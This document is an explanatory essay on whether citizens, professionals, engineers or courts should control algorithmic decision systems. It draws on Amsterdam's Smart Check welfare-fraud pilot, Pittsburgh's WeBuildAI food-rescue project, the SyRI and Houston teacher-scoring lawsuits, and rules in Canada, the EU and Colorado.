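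Kasy's account fits Medicare's WISeR pilot well, because the contractors' pay gives them an interest in refusals that patients don't share. It fits some other cases badly, such as Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals, patients and Epic all wanted the model to find sepsis early, but it mostly didn't, and a vote on its objective wouldn't have changed that. In a related criticism, *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026) argues that knowing what a complex system is supposed to maximise doesn't reveal how it behaves, because it may rely on accidental patterns in the data that nobody can see from the stated objective. The public can choose a system's objective, but still needs technical experts to find out whether its behaviour matches it.

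### A say that doesn't depend on better results

Many supporters of public control expect it to produce better systems. If that were the only reason for it, a panel of experts that produced better systems still would have the stronger claim. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, give a reason that doesn't depend on results:

1. People are one another's equals.
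2. If some people set the conditions under which others live, and those others have no say in return, the first group dominates the second.
3. Systems that decide on benefits, credit or fraud checks set such conditions.
4. Therefore the people subject to these systems are owed a say in them, even if the systems would be no better for it.

Criminal trials follow the same principle. A defendant is entitled to speak even when the evidence is so strong that nothing they say could change the verdict.

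Wielinga and Buijsman also cite experiments on what people regard as fair. In one, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the division, but not when they were given an explanation of how it worked. Of the groups that could change the division, 80% left it as it was. This may show that people value having a say, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may instead have approved of the algorithm's answer because they tried the alternatives and found none better. In either case, the experiment measures what people think is fair, and a company could use a discussion session to make an unfair system popular.

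The argument also shows at most that people are owed a say, which is different from being owed the last word. A say can take several forms. An election gives Reyes some influence over whether her office uses a model. A seat for benefit claimants on the committee that sets the threshold would give people like her much more influence. A phone call before the refusal would have given her a say in her own case, and would probably have mattered more to her than either.

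Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system isn't dominating, in their sense, to the extent that an elected government ordered it, since citizens then had some indirect influence. But a study of Dutch municipalities found that civil servants often introduce systems on their own authority. An elected government can also ignore the people most affected. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt, but people with casual jobs and irregular incomes had no say in whether averaging their income made sense.

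### Objections to public control

Majorities can neglect minorities, and people who depend on benefits are usually a minority. Suppose a city has 100,000 voters, of whom 5,000 apply for help with rent. A stricter threshold would save every voter $2 a year in tax, or $200,000 in total, but it would cost the 5,000 applicants an average of $100 each in late fees and other losses, or $500,000. If everyone votes in their own interest, the stricter threshold wins by 95% to 5%, even though it does more harm than good. Voters may be more generous than this, but applicants would then depend on that generosity, which is hard to reconcile with being equals.

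Wielinga and Buijsman propose guaranteeing representation to groups that others tend to ignore. That gives a benefit claimant more influence over the decision than an ordinary voter has, so somebody has to decide which groups qualify and how much weight they get. Legal rights are another remedy. A ban on using ethnic origin in credit scores, for example, protects a minority regardless of current majority opinion.

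Citizens also have little time. If a panel of 24 people needed four days to consider one system properly, it would use 96 working days. Doing this for each of the 47 tools on the British government's register in early 2025 would take more than 4,500. A country could do that once, but it couldn't repeat it whenever a developer retrained a model, so it would have to reserve such panels for a few important choices.

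In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to involving more people more directly in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that this duplicates the ways in which we already govern institutions. A welfare office, for example, answers to a legislature whether or not it uses software. New forms of participation also consume resources in a way that creates injustice, because the people most harmed by a system often have the least time, money and freedom to organise. A single mother with two jobs, for instance, is less likely to attend an evening meeting than a retiree.

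Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, agrees that voting alone may entrench injustice, and adds that elected governments often serve industry and the rich. But Lin notes that Himmelreich's argument is mainly about democracy as elections or adding up votes. It applies less to small, randomly chosen groups who study and discuss a question before deciding. Kasy favours something similar, along with "liquid democracy", in which people vote on each issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. Kasy would also apply democracy to schools and workplaces, so the relevant public for a school's dropout warnings might be its pupils, parents and staff. Autor is sympathetic but expects appeals to representative democracy to meet with "derisive eyerolls", given the state of Western democracies.

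Lin also warns of "democracy washing". Technology companies use "democratizing AI" to mean giving more people access to their products or helping more people build with them. Free access to a chatbot is useful to a patient, but it gives them no say in whether an insurer uses one to review claims.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann and three co-authors reply that many sceptical arguments are plausible but mistaken, though they concede that democratization may have drawbacks. Himmelreich's point about duplication seems to depend on the case. If a legislature has debated a welfare model, a second public process may add little. But the public has had no say on a model that an official bought without telling anyone, even if the legislature has general authority over that official's office.

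### Technical control

1. The people who build a system know best what it can do and where it fails.
2. Good systems save lives or money, so every month of delay has a cost.
3. Consulting professionals and the public takes months and may lead to worse choices.
4. Therefore the builders should decide.

Few people argue outright that engineers should have the last word, but some philosophers and computer scientists hold a view that could support this. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Holm (2023), who argues that whether an algorithm for referral decisions is legitimate depends only on how accurate and fair it is. If only results matter, whoever gets the best results should be in charge, and that might be the engineers.

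Builders sometimes know about faults before anyone else. Innovaccer told Medicare's administrators that its software wasn't ready, and they launched WISeR anyway about a month later. The officials would have done better to defer to the company. But builders can also be wrong about their products, and they have a financial reason to be optimistic. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model were much better than the independent ones.

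Delaying a useful tool can harm patients. In a Swedish trial, AI raised the share of breast cancers that radiologists caught at screening by 6.7 percentage points. In a country with 10,000 such cancers a year, that is about 670 more caught at screening. Even if some of them would never have caused harm, waiting a year for committees to approve the AI would mean later diagnoses for several hundred women.

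Waiting can also prevent harm. Suppose a system does an amount of good b each month if it works and an amount of harm h each month if it is faulty, and the chance that it is faulty is p. A review takes t months and would find the fault. Without a review, the fault would go unnoticed for T months. Waiting for the review is better on average if

p × h × T > (1 − p) × b × t

The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that people lose while they wait. If the monthly good and harm are equal, the review takes six months and a fault would last three years, waiting is worthwhile when p, the chance of a fault, is above 1 in 7, or about 14%. Epic's first sepsis model was on the market for several years before the Michigan study appeared, and early buyers could reasonably have put the risk above 14%. The Swedish software has been tested in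 a large randomised trial, so its risk is much lower and the case for further delay is weak.

Engineers can help estimate p and t, but they have no special knowledge of how to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation, a judgement that affects b and h. The argument from delay is only a reason to decide quickly, so it supports a health minister who approves a well-tested product in a week as much as an engineer who does.

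### *Against Predictive Optimization*

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) challenge technical control on different grounds. They argue that predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction, usually fails to deliver what its builders promise.

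They illustrate the definition with four ways of choosing students for a college. A fixed minimum test score doesn't count, because it involves no machine learning. A model that imitates past admissions officers doesn't count, because it copies judgements instead of predicting the future. Ranking whole schools by how well their pupils later do at college doesn't count either, because it isn't a decision about individuals. The fourth, a model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades, meets the definition. By this definition, Wisconsin's dropout warnings count, but the Texas essay-scoring engine doesn't.

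The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that were important, still in use and well documented. The eight include Allegheny's screening tool, COMPAS and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. The researchers then checked each one for seven flaws. The table lists each flaw with an example from the paper, and adds how far a human decision-maker would avoid that flaw.

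| Flaw | Example | Would a person avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so tutoring won't help | Sometimes, by asking the student |
| The target isn't what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Partly, but a person's idea of who is "deserving" may be vague |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some areas that use a US bail tool have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its data, so it recommends detaining too many people | Not reliably, since experience gained elsewhere misleads people too |
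| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two facts does about as well as COMPAS with 137 | No |
| Errors differ between groups | Equally reliable scores can't give equal false positive rates if base rates differ | No, because the arithmetic is the same for human decisions |
| Proper appeals use up the time saved | None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision | Partly, since a person can give reasons, but reviewing them also takes time |
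| People change their behaviour to suit the score | Borrowers open store cards they don't need to improve their credit scores | No, because people also tell officials what they want to hear |

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, or 56 out of 56. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because partial evidence can mean that a similar product had the flaw or that the researchers argued it was likely. For a life-insurance tool, all seven entries are partial. The researchers blame this largely on companies' secrecy, which is a good reason to demand information but isn't evidence of a flaw. A flaw can also be present but too small to matter.

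Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, though they don't propose a ban. Developers and the organisations using their products would have to justify each system, whereas until now critics have had to show that each one does harm. They provide 27 questions for assessing whether a system is justified. They would demand more justification from a government than from a private company, more where people can't go elsewhere, and more for burdens such as detention than for opportunities such as a university place. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, for example, would need little justification.

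The presumption would have put the burden on Reyes's office, which predicts future findings of overpayment. But it would not have covered Robodebt, which used no machine learning and made no predictions. Wang and colleagues say that systems outside their definition aren't all legitimate. Still, a law that copied their definition would exclude Robodebt, the system that did the most damage to people on benefits in Australia.

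### Should the alternative face the same test?

Something has to make the decision, and the alternatives to a model have flaws too. Hu writes that keeping an old system is "just as much of a political choice" as adopting a new one. Four of the seven flaws in the table apply to people about as much as to models, and offices have rarely required caseworkers to answer 27 questions before letting them make decisions.

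Wang and colleagues make much of this case themselves. They say human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. Officials who write fixed rules tend to leave the goal vague and never test whether the rule achieves it, and well-organised groups can get their own category added to the rule. Building a model at least requires stating a target, which people can then dispute.

The case for relying on prediction is strongest when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. A forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues argue that most social decisions do affect the outcome. For example, a hospital model once predicted that patients with asthma had a low risk of being readmitted. Their risk was low because doctors had sent them to intensive care, so giving them less care based on the prediction would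 have put them in danger.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Both sides therefore need a comparison, but they disagree about what to do when nobody has made one. Requiring the proposer of a new system to prove that it is better protects existing procedures, including bad ones. But the proposer usually holds the data and gains from the sale, and the new system can repeat one mistake across a whole country. It seems fair to make the proposer pay for the comparison, provided the existing procedure goes through the same test. The car-loan company made such a comparison by assigning applications at random to an algorithm or its staff, and the algorithm did better on both defaults and profit.

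One alternative is a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance. Wang and colleagues suggest it for scarce goods such as college places. If Reyes's office checked 300 applications at random, instead of the 300 that its model picks, it would delay about 75 more honest people and miss about 75 more overpayments, but no group of honest people would be more likely than another to wait. A statistician can't say whether that equality is worth the extra delays and missed overpayments.

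### Where a division of labour is consistent

Two groups can't both have the last word on the same question, but the arguments mostly bear on different questions.

| Argument | Case decisions | Design decisions | Adoption decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals know the field | Strong where they have facts the software lacks | Strong for targets, data and features | Useful as advice |
| Professionals owe a duty to the person | Strong, if they work for that person | Weak, because others' interests count too | Weak |
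| People's interests in the objective conflict | Little bearing | Strong for the target, threshold and fairness measure | Strong |
| People are owed a say as equals | Supports a hearing and an appeal | Supports a voice for those affected | Strong, above all for public bodies |
| Builders know the system's limits | Weak | Strong for choosing and testing the model | Enough to reject a system, not to approve one |
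| Delay costs lives or money | Supports quick decisions by anyone | Supports short reviews | Supports trials before full adoption |

The last entry for builders is lopsided because a system that doesn't work is useless no matter who wants it, while one that works may still be unwanted. The public doesn't need to vote on a model that engineers have shown can't detect sepsis. But even if engineers show that another model can detect benefit fraud, the public may still prefer to pay for more caseworkers.

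For Reyes's office, a consistent division of decisions might have the legislature decide whether to score applicants and how bad a wrongly delayed payment is compared with a missed overpayment. If it judged a missed overpayment to be 2.3 times as bad, statisticians would turn that into a threshold of 0.30 and check that the scores were accurate. Caseworkers would tell the statisticians what back pay looks like and decide each application the model flagged.

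This arrangement can still fail when a caseworker overrules the model. A caseworker who pays Reyes because the extra wages were back pay is using a fact that the model lacked, which is what the case decision is for. But a caseworker who pays every applicant with a score below 0.5, because a threshold of 0.30 seems too harsh, has replaced the legislature's threshold with their own. That caseworker may well be right about the threshold, but has no more authority to change it for everyone than a colleague who thinks it should be 0.1.

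## What happened where professionals, citizens or courts were given a say?

Amsterdam gave experts, welfare recipients and politicians some say over a model for detecting incorrect welfare applications, then dropped the model after a trial in 2023. The city disclosed enough about the project for outsiders to trace who objected, when, and what changed as a result.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate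 fewer people, find more errors among them, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic origin. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

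The Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and advocates, advises the city on behalf of people on welfare. Its members first heard about the plan to use an algorithm to check applications for fraud in autumn 2021, about two years after work began. Many distrusted it because the national government had recently used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. After the council objected, the city reduced the number of variables and excluded some that could introduce bias, including age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". The council had no power to stop the experiment, and the city continued it.

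### Which bias the city tried to remove

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of past applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four ways to compare the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
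|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. By the investigators' labels, which the city admitted were partly subjective, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate (the second row divided by the third).

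The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. An honest applicant might prefer the third, the share wrongly flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate. If the city had succeeded and the model had wrongly flagged, say, 15% of each group, it would still have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (15/53) and 37% of the non-Dutch ones (15/40). The Participation Council could have given a useful opinion on this choice, but it had stopped working with the city two months before the test.

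The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had turned out to be worth investigating, they gave non-Western people less weight and Western people more. They did the reverse for applicants whose cases had turned out to be in order. This removed most of the gap, but full-time parents became even more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged.

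The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing them with software. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the corrected model was fairer than the caseworkers and 20% more accurate.

### The pilot

Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to its official entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

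Part of the problem was probably the threshold. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applications. A model trained on so many suspicious cases tends to score ordinary applicants too high. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but this wouldn't have explained why the bias had changed direction.

Some of the new bias may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 women and 8.2% of 800 men, women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The real rates may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing because the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

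Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this the difficult part of the decision because many of the objections to the model also applied to the caseworkers.

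The Smart Check pilot was a success as a product test because the city decided beforehand what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited scale and stopped when it failed. It was much less successful as a form of public control. The recipients' representatives changed some of the inputs but had no power over whether the city adopted the model, and members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The Participation Council's main objection was that scoring every applicant was out of proportion to the amount of fraud, and this would have applied equally to an accurate model. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have adopted Smart Check despite that objection.

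Publication didn't fully work either. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still says that the model treats groups more equally than the old process and assesses applications better than staff, even though the pilot disproved both claims.

### Letting people write the rules

A charity in Pittsburgh went further than Amsterdam by letting the people involved set an algorithm's priorities. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose which organisation received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer but might mean longer drives.

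Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how 23 donors, volunteers, charity staff and employees of recipient organisations helped build an algorithm to recommend recipients. It took a year:

1. The researchers interviewed people about what mattered and chose eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose who should get the food. Software worked out the weight that person gave to each factor.
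3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. The 15 who finished the process compared the two versions and picked the one that best represented their views. Ten picked the version that had learned from their choices.
4. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings in a vote.

The vote used the Borda rule, in which each voter ranks the m possible recipients and gives m − k points to the one in position k. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

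Suppose the staff rank three pantries A, B, C; the recipient organisations rank them B, C, A; and the volunteers and donors rank them B, A, C. A first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, multiplied by the group's voting weight, which is 46 for the staff, 24 for the recipients and 30 for the volunteers and donors. Pantry A gets 46 × 2 + 30 × 1, or 122 points. Pantry B gets 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 30 × 2, or 154, and wins. The staff have the largest vote, but their first choice loses to the pantry that everyone else prefers.

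The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the staff had made. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's choices. The median poverty rate of the areas receiving food would have been 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The process also showed that many volunteers cared less about short drives than the staff had expected.

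These results come from a simulation, and the researchers left a real-world trial for later. The results also don't show that participation caused the improvement. The staff's habit of choosing organisations they had recently dealt with was easy to improve on, and choosing at random spread the donations even more evenly. To find out what participation added, the researchers would have needed to compare their algorithm with one that used weights chosen by experts alone.

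The people who eat the food had no vote and were represented by employees of the recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for the people who eat the food, and that they knew little about how deliveries worked. Nearly all the participants were white. One volunteer came to trust the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

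### Families and workers who wanted something else

The participants in Pittsburgh could decide how the algorithm should work, but the charity had already decided to use one. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked people affected by child-protection models whether agencies should use such models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom an agency had investigated. They explained how the models score families, asked what an ideal system for protecting children would look like, and had each person write down at least four ideas for change.

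Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought would make existing problems worse. Some suggested using the data to evaluate the agencies and the people who work in them. They also proposed tools that would tell teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when a report isn't necessary, and tools to direct help to families before any maltreatment happens. Others wanted changes that needed little or no technology.

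We can't tell from the workshops what most families think. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents, some of whom were trained advocates, and spoke to few people who had been in foster care as children. But the choice of questions clearly affected what they learned. Researchers in an earlier study, run in partnership with a child-protection agency, had asked about specific design choices. Stapleton's team worked independently of any agency, so they could ask whether the models should exist, but no agency had to act on the answers.

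Organised opposition can stop an algorithm even when workshop participants have no power to do so. Stapleton and colleagues mention that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children might end up in the juvenile justice system.

### Consultation as a formality

Projects that call themselves participatory rarely let people reject the technology. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on designing AI with the people it affects. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. Only eight gave them a say in technical choices such as the type of model, its objective or its threshold.

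Most consultation was brief. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Project leaders chose most participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three involved the community from beginning to end. One researcher admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing.

That argument holds if two hours produce a better system and nobody exaggerates what happened, as an agency would if it cited a short workshop on screen colours as evidence that the public accepted the model. The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to do more, but they had too little time and money, and managers had often already decided to use AI.

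*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture. Of its 131 participatory AI projects, 85 involved people in defining the problem and 72 in governance, but only nine in developing the model. The two reviews are compatible because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Neither review shows how common real influence is across all AI projects, since most consult nobody and so appear in neither.

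### What two courts could order

Courts, unlike most consultations, can stop a system against its owner's wishes. But they need a legal ground to do so, and secrecy was the deciding issue in the two best-known cases.

SyRI let Dutch government bodies combine their records on residents, including data on work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and search them for signs of fraud. Officials could investigate anyone its risk model flagged. Municipalities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and two writers sued the state in 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them.

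In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But the state wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, and it had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. As a result, neither the judges nor the residents could check whether the intrusion was justified.

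Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a treaty. The court did so with the SyRI law, which removed the system's legal basis nationwide, and the government didn't appeal. Because the judges hadn't seen the model, they couldn't establish whether it discriminated. They also left open whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the question that later decided the SCHUFA case. The judgment didn't prohibit fraud models in general, so the state could still pass a new law with better safeguards, and Amsterdam could go on developing Smart Check.

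The Houston case concerned teachers' jobs. From about 2011, Houston's school district evaluated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a scoring system from the software company SAS. It estimated how much more or less a teacher's pupils had improved on tests than similar pupils across Texas, and then calculated

index = teacher's estimated effect / standard error of that estimate

Teachers with an index of 2 or more were rated well above average, and those with −2 or less were rated well below. For example, if a class improved by 3 points less than expected and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's index was −2. The district used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers.

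The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and even the teachers' expert, who got limited access to it, couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also said it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's.

In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim about fair procedure could go to trial, because teachers with a protected right to their jobs could lose them over a wrong score that nobody outside the company could check. The judge rejected their other main argument, that the scores were too inaccurate to use. Under the US Constitution, a public employer's policy of this kind needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a crude measure of teaching can meet that standard.

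The judge therefore had no power to demand a better formula. If the teachers had won at trial, the court could have overturned the policy of dismissing people based on secret scores, but SAS would have kept its secrets. The school board let the contract with SAS lapse in 2016 after a tied vote, and the district settled in October 2017, before the case went to trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the scores couldn't be verified.

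In both cases, a government that had fully explained its system might have won without changing its model. This limits what courts can do about a system that is fully explained but unwise. In Robodebt, by contrast, a court could object to the calculation itself, because it broke the law on how to calculate a debt.

### Rules in Canada, the EU and Colorado

Legislation can require consultation or publication before anyone is harmed or sues. Three of the best-known attempts have produced little evidence so far, partly because politicians delayed or replaced two of them.

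Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government policy rather than a statute, has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It doesn't cover provinces or companies. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. At Level II and above, the department must get an expert review and publish a plain-language summary. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

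The questionnaire asks whether the department consulted people outside the government, but the answer mainly affects the score. Departments earn points for precautions, including consultation, and those that earn at least 80% of the available points can take 15% off the system's impact score. A system with an impact score of 55% would start at Level III (51% to 75%), where a person must make the final decision. The reduction would move it to Level II, where software may decide alone. Consulting people can therefore help a department avoid the requirement for a human decision.

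Canada is the only one of the three with a record of compliance, and that record is limited. By 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had found about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the 300 don't make decisions about people or are older than the directive, so this gap doesn't measure how often departments broke the rules. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems meet the new requirements.

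The EU's AI Act classes many of the AI systems used in hospitals, schools, welfare offices and banks as high-risk, including those that mark exams, assess eligibility for benefits or score borrowers. Their developers must manage risks, test the systems and make human oversight possible. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers, and life and health insurers must assess how such a system could affect people's rights before using it. The act encourages them to involve the people affected but doesn't require it. National authorities can order a company to fix a system or take it off the market.

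None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026), less than a week before the original deadline.

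Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it would have required users to assess the systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, told CBS News that the old one "was pretty aggressive".

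Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It mainly helps people question decisions about themselves, as California's SB 1120 does for patients, and gives the public little control over which systems companies adopt. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

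| | Canada's directive | EU high-risk rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be consulted | Expert reviewers, from Level II upwards | Nobody affected, though the act encourages it | No general duty to consult the public |
| Who may stop a system | The department, or the Treasury Board by refusing approval at Level IV | National authorities | No regulator approves systems in advance; the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation |
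| What becomes public | Impact assessments and summaries of expert reviews | Entries in an EU database, with some exceptions | Mainly notices to the people affected |
| Start date | April 2020, revised June 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2027, unless a court delays it |

### What changed, and how long it took

A fair test for all these forms of control is whether they changed how a system works or whether anyone uses it.

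| Who had a say | Change in design | Change in adoption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Fewer variables, and no use of age | None | About six months |
| Amsterdam's alderman | None | Ended the project | Four years after work began |
| Food donors, volunteers and charities in Pittsburgh | Set the algorithm's priorities | None; the study tested it only on past donations | One year |
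| Parents and workers in the child-protection workshops | None reported | None reported | Seven workshops |
| The court in the SyRI case | None | Ended the system | Almost two years |
| The Houston teachers | None | Won a ban on dismissals based on unverifiable scores | Three and a half years |
| Canada's directive | Unclear from the public record | Unclear from the public record | In force for more than six years |
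| The EU and Colorado rules | None yet | None yet | Not yet in force |

People who took part while developers were still building a system changed its design within a year. Stopping a system took longer and needed someone with the power to reject it, such as a judge or an alderman. Delays in court did the most harm because SyRI and the Houston scores were affecting people while the cases went on. The four years spent on Smart Check did less harm because most of that time went into development and tests that had no consequences for applicants.

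Giving the Participation Council a veto would have ended Smart Check in March 2022, 20 months before it actually ended, and saved some of the money. It might also have kept the city from comparing the model with its caseworkers, which is how officials got figures on the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said recipients had always told the city that the old process was discriminatory. By mid-2025 the city had postponed its promised report on that bias several times, and caseworkers were still choosing whom to investigate.
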